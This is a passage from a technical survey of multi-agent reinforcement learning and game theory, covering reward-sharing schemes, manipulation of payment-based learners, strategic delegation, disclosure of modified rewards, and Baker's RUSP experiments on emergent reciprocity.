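DRIVE needs the least information, but it depends on honest reports. In the running example, a defector that reports its reward of 4 trains on 0, while one that stays silent still trains on 4. The paper acknowledges that DRIVE cannot punish an agent that defects and never reports. The sender uses the lowest answer it receives, so in larger groups a defector that reports faces a penalty as long as one neighbour answers truthfully. For the same reason, a single neighbour can impose an undeserved penalty by returning a large negative number, however many others are honest.

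In *PIMbot* (2023), Nikkhoo, Li and colleagues tested deliberate misuse of LIO with simulated robots. They put one manipulative agent in each group and ran the prisoner's dilemma and Escape Rooms with two and four agents ten times each.

In one attack, the manipulative agent pays others as usual but ignores what they pay it. Its own gradient then always favours defection, while the others still learn to cooperate from its payments. It consistently earned more than its partners in the experiments. In the prisoner's dilemma, the pair missed the best joint outcome. In the Escape Room, where someone has to take the door anyway, the group found the best outcome sooner. This took 12,500 episodes instead of 20,000 with two agents, and 10,500 instead of 14,000 with four, probably because payments could no longer draw the manipulative agent to the lever, so the roles settled earlier.

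In another attack, an agent sends every other agent a constant payment of 50 at each step, whatever they do. Escape Room groups succeeded some of the time during the first 1,800 episodes, while they were still exploring, and then their success rate fell sharply. Nikkhoo and colleagues explain that the 50 is so much larger than all other rewards that the gradient is zero and the policies stop changing. This isn't quite right, because a constant payment leaves the expected gradient in the running example unchanged, as before, although such a large one makes sampled gradients much noisier. In the Escape Room, the payment also gives agents a reason not to escape, because an episode ends when someone leaves through the door, and an agent that gets 50 at every step earns more if nobody ever leaves.

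An agent can also harm its group without changing the payments. When the manipulative agent stayed still, groups that needed every member never succeeded. A four-agent group that needed only two agents at the lever and one at the door still reached the best outcome without that agent's help.

A payer can harm a recipient without intending to manipulate it. *Deception in Social Learning* (2021) warns that algorithms that let agents reshape others' rewards can lead an agent into policies that are against its own interest. In a mild case from Yang and colleagues' experiments, only one agent in an Escape Room could use the door. The other, a plain learner, kept pulling the lever even though its average reward, including payments, was below the zero it would have got by staying put. The payer had trained it to cooperate early on, and as the learner explored less, it stopped discovering that the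 payments no longer made up for what it lost by pulling the lever.

These papers propose several safeguards but test none of them. Nikkhoo and colleagues suggest having agents keep exploring independently of the payment system, having a central unit manage the exchange, or changing tasks to depend on fewer robots. The DRIVE paper suggests random audits and combining reports in ways that tolerate false ones. Yang and colleagues note that LIO recipients cannot refuse a payment, and that a more capable agent might accept only some.

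In the running example, if recipients rejected anything above an agreed cap, they would no longer receive 50, but they would still learn nothing about cooperating from a constant payment at the cap. Deducting payments from the sender's own reward would make it ruinous to send a constant 50. Neither rule would stop an agent from ignoring the payments it receives, because the other agents cannot see inside its training.

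## Choosing whether to reveal a modified reward

A modified reward stays inside the training code unless the designer discloses it, whereas a payment reaches the agent it is meant for. Suppose a designer controls one agent and cares only about that agent's original reward. If the other agent's behaviour stayed the same, training on the original reward would be best by definition, so a modification can help only by changing what the other agent does.

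This cannot work against a selfish agent in the running example, because agent 2's gradient is $-1$ whatever it knows about agent 1. It can work only in a game where agent 2's best action depends on agent 1's action. The standard example in economics is a market with two sellers.

### A quantity-setting market

Two agents sell the same good and choose how much to produce. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are their outputs, the price is $1 - x_1 - x_2$, and production costs nothing. Agent 1's original reward is its profit, $x_1(1 - x_1 - x_2)$, whose gradient with respect to $x_1$ is $1 - 2x_1 - x_2$. Its best output is therefore $(1 - x_2)/2$, and agent 2's is $(1 - x_1)/2$. Two selfish agents end up producing $1/3$ each, at a price of $1/3$, and each earns $1/9$.

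Now designer 1 puts a weight $w$ on agent 2's profit. The gradient becomes $1 - 2x_1 - (1+w)x_2$, and agent 1's best output is

$$x_1 = \frac{1 - (1+w)\,x_2}{2}.$$

At $w = -1$, agent 1 maximises its profit minus its rival's, and it produces $1/2$ whatever agent 2 does. If a selfish agent 2 knows agent 1's reward, it cuts its output to $1/4$. The price falls to $1/4$, agent 1 earns $1/8$ and agent 2 earns $1/16$. No other weight would earn agent 1 more against a selfish agent, because when agent 2 responds in its own interest, agent 1's profit is $x_1(1 - x_1)/2$, which is highest at an output of $1/2$.

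If agent 2 doesn't find out, it keeps producing $1/3$. The price is then $1/6$ and agent 1 earns only $1/12$, less than the $1/9$ it would have earned with its original reward. So designer 1 gains from this modification if agent 2 knows about it and loses otherwise.

The gain also depends on designer 2 leaving its own agent selfish. Suppose both designers choose weights and both agents know them. If agent 2 has weight $w_2$, it responds with $x_2 = (1 - (1+w_2)x_1)/2$, which makes agent 1's profit

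$$\frac{x_1\,\big[1 - (1 - w_2)\,x_1\big]}{2}.$$

This is highest at $x_1 = 1/(2(1 - w_2))$, so designer 1 wants a weight that leads its agent to produce this amount. If both agents have the same weight $w$, each produces $1/(3+w)$. Setting the two expressions equal gives $2(1-w) = 3 + w$, or $w = -1/3$. Each designer thus subtracts a third of the rival's profit from its own agent's reward. Each agent produces $3/8$, the price is $1/4$, and profit falls to $3/32$.

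Designers who can choose only between this weight and none face a prisoner's dilemma of their own (agent 1's profit first):

| | Agent 2 selfish | Agent 2 has weight −1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 selfish | 0.111, 0.111 | 0.090, 0.120 |
| Agent 1 has weight −1/3 | 0.120, 0.090 | 0.094, 0.094 |

If the designers can choose any weights, there are other pairs that neither designer would want to change. If designer 1 has announced a weight of $-1$, designer 2 does best to leave agent 2 selfish, because agent 1's output is then fixed. Total output is $3/4$ in all these pairs, so the designer who commits first can take the larger share. If the two goods differ even slightly, only the pair with equal weights remains.

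The game of Chicken, where two defectors get 0 each and a lone cooperator gets 1, has the same structure. An agent with a weight below $-1/4$ defects whatever it expects the other agent to do. A selfish agent that knows this cooperates and gets 1, while the defector gets 4. If both designers give their agents such a weight, both agents defect and get 0.

### Price-setting markets

The result can reverse when the agents set prices. *The equivalence of price and quantity competition with delegation* (Miller and Pazgal, 2001) analyzes a market for two similar goods in which agent 1 sells $1 - p_1 + z\,p_2$ units at price $p_1$. The number $z$, between 0 and 1, measures how many customers switch to agent 1 when agent 2 raises its price. A selfish agent 1 sets $p_1 = (1 + z\,p_2)/2$, so it charges more when agent 2 charges more.

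Designer 1 now wants agent 2 to expect a high price from agent 1, because agent 2 will then raise its own. A positive weight creates that expectation by making agent 1 less willing to take customers from agent 2. Miller and Pazgal find that both designers choose a weight of $z/(2-z)$. With $z = 1/2$, the weight is $+1/3$, and disclosure raises the price buyers pay from 0.667 to 0.75 and each agent's profit from 0.444 to 0.469.

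A short calculation gives the direction in both kinds of market. If agent 1 changes its action $x_1$ and agent 2 responds, agent 1's profit $\pi_1$ changes by

$$\frac{\partial \pi_1}{\partial x_1} + \frac{\partial \pi_1}{\partial x_2}\cdot\frac{d x_2}{d x_1}.$$

At a selfish agent's optimum the first term is zero, so the sign of the product determines whether designer 1 wants its agent to choose a higher or lower action. In the quantity-setting market both factors are negative, because agent 2's output hurts agent 1 and agent 2 cuts its output when agent 1 expands. In the price-setting market both factors are positive. The product is therefore positive in both markets, and designer 1 wants its agent to choose a higher output or price than a selfish agent would, although the higher output hurts agent 2 and the higher price helps it.

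If the agents in Miller and Pazgal's market set quantities instead, the designers choose negative weights of $-z/(2+z)$, which approach the $-1/3$ found above as the goods become identical. With $z = 1/2$ the weight is $-0.2$, and profit falls from 0.48 to 0.469. Profit is the same as in the price-setting case because, as Miller and Pazgal prove, both kinds of competition lead to the same prices and outputs under the weights the designers choose. They also show that the best weight for an agent depends on whether its rival sets a price or a quantity, not on what the agent itself sets. A designer therefore needs to know what the other agent controls before deciding whether to make its own agent aggressive or mild.

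### Incentives that competitors can see

Economists call this strategic delegation: an owner gives a manager incentives that differ from the owner's own goal, because of their effect on competitors. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, set it out in two stages. The owners of competing firms first choose how to reward their managers, and the managers then compete, knowing each other's contracts. Each manager maximises

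$$\alpha \cdot \text{profit} + (1-\alpha)\cdot\text{sales revenue}.$$

With $\alpha$ below 1 a manager counts only part of the firm's costs and so produces more. (In the market above, where production is free, revenue equals profit and this contract would change nothing.)

In quantity-setting markets, owners choose $\alpha$ below 1. For two firms with equal costs, each firm's profit falls to 72% of what it would be if both managers maximised profit. In price-setting markets, owners choose $\alpha$ above 1, which discourages price cuts and raises both firms' profits. Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, reached the same two conclusions in the same year. Fershtman and Judd also show that in quantity-setting markets the distortion shrinks as the number of firms grows, and a monopolist has no reason for it.

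Fershtman and Judd argue that owners give managers incentives instead of ordering them to produce a fixed amount because owners don't know demand or costs in advance and want managers to respond to both. Designers give agents rewards instead of fixed actions for much the same reason.

Owners with a wider choice of contracts can earn more than $3/32$. *Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1991) shows that if contracts are common knowledge, every Pareto-optimal outcome of a game can become the unique subgame-perfect equilibrium of the game between delegates. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no player can do better without another doing worse, and an equilibrium is subgame-perfect if it doesn't depend on threats that nobody would carry out. In the quantity-setting market, one such outcome is an output of $1/4$ and a profit of $1/8$ each. A single weight cannot produce this outcome,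 because designers who choose only weights always end up with a total output of $3/4$, so the theorem needs richer contracts. Even with those, an efficient outcome is possible but not guaranteed, because the owners still have to choose the right contracts.

Letting owners revise their contracts has a similar effect. *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate* studies a quantity-setting market in which owners can renegotiate before the contracts become common knowledge. The owners can then reach any profit from the usual delegation level up to the joint maximum.

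### Incentives that competitors cannot see

All these results assume that each side knows the other's contract. In *Game-Playing Agents*, Katz (1991) asks whether a secret contract can still serve as a commitment. According to *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002), the answer is that when contracts are secret, a game has the same Nash equilibrium outcomes with delegation as without it.

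In the quantity-setting market, for example, suppose agent 2 believes that agent 1 has a weight of $-1$, and so produces $1/4$. Designer 1 would then want to secretly restore agent 1's original reward, because agent 1 would produce $3/8$ and earn 0.141 instead of 0.125. Designer 2 can foresee this, and so has no reason to believe that the weight is $-1$. The only outputs consistent with this reasoning are the selfish ones, $1/3$ each.

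For this result, Katz assumes that the owner and manager have the same preferences over income and effort, and that everyone knows a contract exists that solves the ordinary problems of employing someone. He expects these conditions to fail in most real cases. When they do, terms that an owner includes only to motivate the manager or to share risk may also commit the manager to a way of acting in the market.

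Koçkesen and Ok describe another exception, in which outsiders can see that a player has hired a delegate but cannot see the contract. In their example, player 1 offers player 2 either \$1 or \$5 out of \$6, and both get nothing if player 2 refuses. Without a delegate, player 2 would accept \$1, so player 1 offers \$1. But player 2 could hire a delegate who earns a fee only by refusing a low offer or accepting a high one. Player 1 would offer \$5 if it saw this contract. Even if it sees only that player 2 has hired a delegate, it can infer that the delegate will refuse \$1, because nobody would pay for one who accepts it. Koçkesen and Ok argue that delegation is therefore the only reasonable outcome if hiring is cheap enough. Fershtman and Kalai (1997), in *Unobserved Delegation*, also find that hidden delegation can benefit the player who delegates, depending on the type of delegation, whether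 the game may repeat, and how likely others are to observe the contract.

### Learning a reward from behaviour

Katz's result is about players who work out what the other side would do. A gradient learner doesn't reason about the other agent's reward, but it can still respond to that reward through the other agent's actions. In the quantity-setting market, agent 2's gradient is $1 - 2x_2 - x_1$, which contains agent 1's output but not agent 1's reward. If a new reward makes agent 1 produce more, agent 2's gradient turns negative, and agent 2 learns to produce less without being told about the new reward.

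Suppose both agents start by producing $1/3$ and learn with a step size of 0.1, and designer 1 switches agent 1 to $w = -1$ without telling anyone. Agent 1 raises its output faster than agent 2 lowers its own, so agent 1's profit first falls, from 0.111 to 0.108 after four steps. After eight steps it is above its starting level again, and it then approaches 0.125, the same profit as with disclosure. If agent 2 had instead received agent 1's reward function and computed its best response, it would have produced $1/4$ from the start, and agent 1's profit would never have been below 0.125. When both agents learn, disclosure therefore mainly avoids the lower profit during the transition. Fershtman and Judd similarly expect managers to learn each other's true incentives through repeated play.

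Designer 1 commits its agent by leaving the modified reward in place while agent 2 adapts. At outputs of $1/2$ and $1/4$, a selfish agent 1 would have a gradient of $-1/4$ and would cut its output, but the weight of $-1$ keeps its output at $1/2$. If designer 1 restores the original reward after agent 2 has stopped learning, agent 1 gets the 0.141 from the secret switch. If agent 2 is still learning, both outputs drift back to $1/3$ and that gain disappears.

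Behaviour reveals less than disclosure does, though. When agent 1 produces $1/2$, agent 2 cannot tell whether agent 1 is a committed rival, a badly trained selfish agent or a fixed program. These would behave differently if agent 2 changed its output, but agent 2 can tell them apart only by making that change. An agent that has stopped learning or plays only once cannot do this, so disclosure matters most for such agents.

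### Which preferences survive

*Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) studies which rewards would survive in a population, rather than which ones designers would choose. Individuals meet at random and play a two-person game. They act on their own preferences but reproduce according to the game's actual payoffs. This is similar to training agents on many modified rewards and keeping the agents that earn the most original reward.

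A stable outcome must be efficient if individuals can see each other's preferences, and must be a Nash equilibrium if they cannot. In the running example, this means mutual cooperation when preferences are visible and mutual defection when they are hidden.

The inequity-averse agent from the earlier example, which prefers to cooperate if its partner cooperates more than half the time, shows how this can happen. Suppose 60% of a population consists of such agents and the rest are selfish:

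| Average original reward | Preferences visible | Preferences hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Inequity-averse agent | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Selfish agent | 1 | 2.8 |

With visible preferences, inequity-averse agents can cooperate with each other and defect against selfish ones, so they earn more and spread. With hidden preferences, they cooperate with everyone, because 60% is enough to make cooperating worthwhile to them. Selfish agents then exploit them and spread instead. Seeing a partner's reward would not protect an agent with a fixed weight above one third, which cooperates with defectors too. (Hiding payoffs is not always harmful, since uncertainty about them can itself sustain cooperation in some repeated games.)

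### When no agent uses the others' payoffs

Disclosure could also help agents settle on an equilibrium, whether or not it is cooperative. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, call a learning process *uncoupled* if each agent adjusts its strategy without using the other agents' payoff functions, though it may use its own payoffs and everyone's current strategies. They prove that no smooth, deterministic uncoupled process that depends on current strategies but not past ones is guaranteed to converge to a Nash equilibrium, even in games with only one. The theorem doesn't assume that agents are rational or even that they try to increase their payoffs.

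One of the paper's two proofs uses three agents in a circle, each choosing between two actions. Each agent earns about 1 if its action differs from the next agent's, and nothing otherwise. In the only equilibrium, all three play each action about half the time. Agent 1's exact probability depends on agent 3's payoffs, because agent 1 must randomize so that agent 3 is indifferent between its two actions.

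Suppose a small change in agent 3's payoffs moves agent 1's equilibrium probability from 50% to 52%. Agent 1's own payoffs have not changed, so an uncoupled rule must update its probability the same way in both games. For the new equilibrium to hold, agent 1 must stay at 52% when the others are at 50%. It then also stays at 52% in the original game, where it should return to 50%. The same is true of the other two agents. None of the three is pulled back toward its own equilibrium probability, and Hart and Mas-Colell show that some small disturbance must then grow.

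Plain policy gradients are uncoupled even when every reward function is disclosed, because each agent's update uses only its own payoffs. Training on $r_1 + w\,r_2$ brings in the other agent's payoffs, but it also changes the game, and in the modified game each agent still uses only its own payoffs. With disclosure, the theorem stops applying only if an agent's update rule uses the disclosed functions, for example by computing the equilibrium and moving toward it.

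Many games don't require this. Uncoupled processes can reach equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, in games solvable by ruling out inferior actions, such as the prisoner's dilemma, and in some other families. The circling in matching pennies is therefore a weakness of plain gradients, not of uncoupled learning in general. Uncoupled processes can also reach correlated equilibria, in which a shared signal recommends an action to each agent and no agent gains by ignoring it. Hart and Mas-Colell, in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, later showed that random experimentation and some memory also help. When a game has equilibria in which nobody randomises, remembering the last two periods of play is enough to reach one.

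Information about others' payoffs can also make the agents worse off. In *Learning in Cournot Oligopoly*, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (1999) ran quantity-setting markets with human participants. Telling participants about their rivals' profits made the markets more competitive.

Imitation would explain this. In the market above, all output sells at the same price, so whoever produces more earns more. Suppose agent 1 produces $1/2$ and earns $1/8$, while agent 2 produces $1/4$ and earns $1/16$. If agent 2 sees both profits and copies the more successful agent, total output rises to 1, the price falls to zero and neither earns anything. Two agents with a weight of $-1$ would end up at the same point. Agent 2 could tell from its rival's realised reward that producing more had earned more, but not what would happen if both did it. A selfish gradient learner would not make this mistake, since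 it would respond only to its own profit.

### Disclosing only if the other side does

A designer may hesitate to disclose first. In Chicken, an agent with a weight above one half always cooperates. If its designer reveals this to a selfish agent, the selfish agent defects and gets 4, leaving the cooperator with 1. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) therefore study agents that can make their disclosure conditional on the other's. Each agent must be able to bind itself to such a condition and check that the other has done so. Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* that this approach requires agents to reveal their models' source code, which may be impractical.

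Suppose only 40% of the agents in the population above are inequity-averse and preferences are hidden. The inequity-averse agents don't cooperate, because each needs a better than even chance of meeting a cooperator, so everyone gets 1. If each agent instead offers to prove its reward to any partner that does the same, two inequity-averse agents can recognise each other and get 3 each. Inequity-averse agents then average 1.8, while selfish agents still get 1. A selfish agent gains nothing by proving its reward, and nothing by refusing, because its partner takes a refusal as a sign that it is selfish.

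A selfish agent does gain from a false proof that it is inequity-averse, because its partner then cooperates and it gets 4 by defecting. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2019) models a population in which some individuals can deceive others about their preferences. It shows that, under mild assumptions, an efficient outcome is stable if and only if the gain from deviating is smaller than the effective cost of deception. In the running example, defecting against a cooperator gains 1, so the effective cost of faking a reward would have to be more than 1 for cooperation to be stable.

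For trained agents, a verifier has to confirm what the reward function is, that the designer used it in training, that the training worked, and that nobody has retrained the agent since. Reading the finished policy instead is difficult. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* that a neural network's parameters mean little to another agent, and that no general method can verify what an arbitrary program will do.

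Agents can avoid some of these problems by committing to actions instead of rewards. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* credits Schelling's work of 1956 and 1960 with the idea of committing through an agent, such as a delegate with irreversible instructions. In the prisoner's dilemma, an unconditional promise to cooperate is useless, but a promise to cooperate only if the other side makes the same promise can work.

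Zhu and colleagues let policy-gradient learners discover such agreements. In each round, every agent proposes an action for itself, sees all the proposals, and decides whether to commit. If all commit, the environment makes them carry out their proposals. Otherwise each acts as it likes. Suppose both agents in the running example have proposed to cooperate and would defect without an agreement. If they commit with probabilities $c_1$ and $c_2$, agent 1 expects

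$$3c_1c_2 + 1\cdot(1 - c_1c_2) = 1 + 2c_1c_2.$$

Its gradient with respect to $c_1$ is $2c_2$, which is positive as long as agent 2 sometimes commits. Zhu and colleagues prove that mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of this extended game and that no other equilibrium is better for either agent. During training, each agent also accounts for how its proposals affect the others' decisions to commit, using their actual policies or its own estimates of them. In several social dilemmas, their agents earned more reward than independent learners and than agents that could sign contracts to transfer rewards. The agents don't have to disclose their rewards or their code, but the environment must be able to enforce their agreements.

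## Revealing preferences with certainty or with noise

If nothing in the environment enforces agreements, an agent has to judge for itself whether its partner will cooperate in return. The designer could help by telling each agent how much weight the others place on its reward. Although Dekel and colleagues found that visible preferences support efficient outcomes, inexact weights can work better than exact ones for policy-gradient learners, because an agent that is unsure about its partner has a reason to watch what the partner does.

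### New weights in every episode

The main evidence comes from Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*. The method, RUSP for short, changes the weights in every training episode instead of fixing them in advance:

1. Divide the agents at random into groups, some of which may contain a single agent.
2. For each agent, draw a random number between 0 and 1 for its own reward and one for the reward of every other member of its group. Divide these numbers by their sum, so that the agent's shares add up to 1.
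3. Give each agent its own noisy copy of everyone's shares, along with the amount of noise in each figure.
4. Train the agents on the modified rewards with PPO.

If $T_{ij}$ is the share that agent $i$ gives to agent $j$'s original reward, agent $i$ trains on

$$r_i' = \sum_j T_{ij}\,r_j,$$

while agent $k$ observes a value drawn from a normal distribution centred on $T_{ij}$. The spread of that distribution is itself random, between zero and a limit $\sigma_{\max}$, and Baker draws it separately for each agent and each relationship.

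Suppose agent 1 draws 0.8 for its own reward and 0.4 for agent 2's. Its shares are then two thirds and one third, which corresponds to $w = 0.5$. Agent 2 might observe the one-third share as 0.36 with a spread of 0.05, while agent 1 observes it as 0.9 with a spread of 0.5. Agent 2 then knows more about agent 1's reward than agent 1 does, and each agent knows how reliable its own observation is.

The noise affects only the policies. During training, each agent's critic receives the true shares, the other agents' noisy figures and their noise levels. Training is therefore centralised, with complete disclosure to the algorithm.

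After training, Baker removes all sharing and all noise. Every agent then has its original reward and can see this from exact figures. The test therefore measures cooperation among selfish agents rather than agents with prosocial rewards.

### Reciprocity in the prisoner's dilemma

In Baker's repeated prisoner's dilemma, each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one cooperates, it gets −2 and the defector gets 4. Cooperating therefore lowers an agent's own reward by 2 and raises the other's by 4, so an agent cooperates with a partner that ignores its past moves only if its weight $w$ exceeds 1/2. With two agents, half the episodes have no sharing. In the rest, each agent's weight exceeds 1/2 with probability 3/4. An agent therefore meets partners with very different incentives.

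Each training episode ends with probability 0.1 after every round, so it lasts ten rounds on average. Against a tit-for-tat partner, an agent that always cooperates earns 20 in total on average, while one that always defects earns 4 in the first round and nothing afterwards. But two selfish learners never discover this, because neither starts out playing tit-for-tat.

In Baker's experiments, selfish agents learned to defect in every round. Agents trained with RUSP learned to cooperate with each other, and learned faster when the noise limit was higher. The RUSP agents also defected more often against a program that always defects than against one that always cooperates, so they hadn't simply learned to cooperate with everyone.

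A further experiment varied how equally group members shared rewards. Reciprocity emerged faster with more noise and with less equal shares. It never emerged when group members shared equally and there was no noise. The most obvious way to train cooperative agents, putting them on teams with a common reward and showing them who is on which team, may therefore fail to produce reciprocity.

### Why certainty discourages watching

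Baker's explanation is that an agent certain of its relationship to another doesn't need to watch the other's behaviour. To see how this could work in the running example, suppose that both agents weigh each other's rewards equally in half the episodes (the sharing episodes) and are selfish in the other half. The gradient $3w - 1$ means that cooperating raises an agent's modified reward by 2 a round in a sharing episode and lowers it by 1 in a selfish one, as long as its partner doesn't react. If both agents know which kind of episode they are in, each can choose its action from that alone, and neither learns to react to the other.

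Now suppose that only agent 2 knows whether an episode is sharing or selfish. It cooperates in sharing episodes and defects in selfish ones, so its opening move reveals the type of episode. Because agent 1 is otherwise uncertain of the type, it learns to copy that move. Copying gives agent 1 a degree of reciprocity of 1, well above the one third that Wolfe and Plotkin's condition requires, so agent 2 gains by cooperating in selfish episodes too.

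Once agent 2 always cooperates, copying it leads to the same actions as cooperating unconditionally. Nothing in training then preserves agent 1's habit of answering defection with defection, so the arrangement could break down. In each training game, however, every agent had a 10% chance of being replaced by an earlier version of the policy, chosen at random from all past versions. Baker found that this greatly stabilised reciprocity, presumably because some of those versions still defected.

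An experiment in the appendix tests whether it is noise that matters or the difference between what the agents know:

| What the two agents receive | Result in the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|
| Different noisy figures, different noise levels | Cooperation with each other, defection against a constant defector |
| Different noisy figures, same noise levels | Cooperation with each other, often with a constant defector too |
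| The same noisy figures and noise levels | Defection, no reciprocity |

Giving both agents the same noise doesn't help, because neither can learn anything about the shares from the other. When the figures differ but are equally reliable, the agents cooperate but don't protect themselves well against exploitation. Only the full method produced strong reciprocity, perhaps because an agent sometimes meets a partner that knows much more than it does.

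Asymmetric information cannot fully explain the reciprocity, though. With unequal shares, Baker's agents could develop it even when both received exact figures, but more slowly and less stably. Variation in the weights alone may make behaviour vary enough for reacting to be worthwhile. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) reports something similar. Agents that learned to respond to partners with varied social preferences made their behaviour depend on the partner, and in some situations coped better with partners they had never met.

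Baker also mentions, without giving measurements, an observation made after the first version of the paper. In most environments, the trained agents did better in the original game when they received correct figures labelled as highly uncertain than when the figures were labelled as exact. This fits the explanation, because the figures are equally accurate in both cases, but only the label marking them as uncertain gives the agent a reason to check them against its partner's behaviour.

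### Judging agents by how they treat others

Reciprocity can also extend to agents that have never met. In *indirect reciprocity*, an agent cooperates with those who have cooperated with others, which requires it to keep track of reputations. Baker tested this with three agents. In each round, two randomly chosen agents played the prisoner's dilemma while the third watched. The average episode lasted 20 rounds.

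In one test, Baker replaced one agent with a program that always defected or always cooperated, and kept a trained agent out of the game until the last round, when it played the program for the first time. The trained agent defected much more often against the program that always defected, so it had used what it saw of earlier games. Selfish agents and RUSP agents trained without noise never learned to do this. Noise was therefore necessary here, whereas in the two-agent game it mainly made reciprocity faster and more stable.

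In a harder test, two trained agents cooperated for a few rounds. One of them then played against the constant defector, and finally the other played against both its former partner and the defector. It should still have trusted its former partner. In some runs it cooperated up to 60% more with that partner than with the defector, but the results were far from perfect. This form of reputation appeared only with noise and frequent play against past versions of the agents.

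All these experiments used shares of zero or more. Baker later tried antisocial preferences, in which an agent gains when another loses, and reports that reputations then emerged much more stably. Baker again gives no figures, but the result is plausible, because an agent has more to gain from knowing how a partner has treated others when that partner may have a reason to hurt it. A designer can thus use negative shares in training to prepare agents for a game in which nobody has them.

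### Partners and outcasts

In a game called Prisoner's Buddy, each of five agents chooses another agent or sits out. Two agents that choose each other get 2 each. If the choice is one-sided, the chooser gets −2 and the chosen agent gets 1. Between scoring rounds, the agents have four steps to signal their choices without risk.

Selfish agents formed no pairs and earned an average of zero. RUSP agents formed pairs that often lasted the whole episode, and the pairs were more stable when the agents trained with more noise. Stable pairs were also more common when agents were divided into groups than when Baker gave every agent a random share in every other agent's reward.

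The survival game Oasis shows how such alliances can affect the agents left out. Three agents move around an area with one source of food. Each starts with 20 units of health and loses 1 per step. The food restores between 2.1 and 2.7 units per step, enough for two agents but not for three. An agent can eat or attack, and each successful attack takes 5 units of health from the victim. An agent receives a reward of 1 for every step it is alive and −100 for dying, after which it waits 100 steps at the edge before returning.

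Selfish agents fought without forming alliances, and their deaths were spread fairly evenly. RUSP agents died less often and earned more on average, but their deaths fell increasingly on one agent. With a noise limit of 1, a single agent accounted for up to 90% of the deaths in an episode, because the other two had joined forces and mostly kept it away from the food. Agents trained without noise showed weaker signs of forming teams and did worse overall.

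This raises social welfare, and some exclusion may be unavoidable when there is food for only two, but the higher total doesn't show who is left out.

The method also needs a lot of training. In Oasis, 1,000 training iterations took about 3.8 million episodes, and agents with permanent teams of two and one still controlled the food better than RUSP agents did. Baker tested only small groups and expects credit assignment to become harder as groups grow.

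### Doubt between rational players

The idea that doubt about another player's payoffs can sustain cooperation is much older than these experiments. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) considers rational players who repeat the game a known number of times. If both know everything about each other, they defect in every round, because defecting is best in the last round and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier round in turn.

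Now suppose player 2 thinks there is a small probability $\delta$ that player 1 always plays tit-for-tat. If player 1 defects in the round after player 2 cooperates, it reveals that it is an ordinary selfish player, and both defect from then on. Player 1 therefore gets the temptation payoff in at most one round. Imitating tit-for-tat keeps player 2 uncertain, which is worth more to player 1 when more rounds remain.

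With the rewards of the running example, their calculation shows that player 1 certainly imitates tit-for-tat while more than

$$2 + \frac{5}{\delta}$$

rounds remain. That is 52 rounds if $\delta$ is 10%. The number doesn't depend on the length of the game. If the players reach an equilibrium that could not be improved for one without harming the other, they cooperate in at least the first 947 of 1,000 rounds. Kreps and colleagues note that the bounds are loose, so cooperation may last longer. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the model with human participants and found that it predicted their behaviour well.

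A tit-for-tat player's choice depends on earlier rounds, so it can't be described just by changing the player's payoffs in each round. Kreps and colleagues therefore also study doubt about the payoffs of a single round. Each player thinks the other might prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperator, which in the running example means valuing lone defection at less than 3. Selfish players can then cooperate until the last few rounds. But if only one player's payoffs are in doubt, both defect throughout. Even with doubt on both sides, cooperation is only one possible equilibrium, because each player has to expect the other to cooperate.

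A designer can therefore destroy cooperation by revealing one agent's selfish reward, even if the other agent's reward remains hidden. But this works only if the revealed reward becomes common knowledge. In another of their examples, player 2 knows that player 1 is not a tit-for-tat player, and player 1 is aware that player 2 knows, but player 2 is unsure whether player 1 is aware. Cooperation still survives until near the end, with player 1 keeping up the pretence and player 2 acting as if it believed it. Full reciprocal disclosure, as defined here, would allow this cooperation.

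Baker cites this work by Kreps and colleagues, whose players are uncertain during play and would defect without that uncertainty. Baker's agents are instead uncertain during training and receive exact figures in the test. Because Baker's training episodes have no fixed last round, cooperation can be an equilibrium without any uncertainty, and the noise helps learners find it.

### Noise that makes no difference or does harm

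Baker found that adding noise was unimportant in the apple-harvesting and river-cleaning games, where random shares were enough to bring about cooperation. The agents' total reward was similar to that in earlier work, although Baker didn't compare the results directly because the learning algorithms differed.

Noise can also reduce cooperation if agents have no other information to rely on. Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment*, trained agents in a two-player game in which each could keep four coins or put them into a common pot, which was multiplied by a factor $f$ and split equally. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when $f$ is between 1 and 2, but when $f$ is above 2, even a selfish agent does best by contributing.

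The agents observed $f$ with noise that had a standard deviation of 2. This is a lot when the true values run from 0.5 to 3.5. At $f = 3.5$, an agent would see a figure below 2 about 23% of the time and could mistake the game for one in which it should defect. The effect on cooperation was large:

| Share of cooperative actions | $f = 1.5$ | $f = 3.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Exact value of $f$ | 0.78 | 0.98 |
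| Noisy value | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| Noisy value, with the partner's reputation | 0.33 | 0.65 |

Without reputations, these agents couldn't see what their partners had done, so they could not learn to react to it under uncertainty. Marking agents' reputations as good or bad restored part of the cooperation. The noise also affected the value of the common pot, not how much one agent cared about another, and the agents were deep Q-networks instead of policy-gradient learners. Noise does not always reduce cooperation in this kind of game. In *Learning in Multi-Objective Public Goods Games with Non-Linear Utilities* (2024), where agents value their payoffs differently, the same amount of noise raised average cooperation.

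### Revealing or hiding a goal through actions

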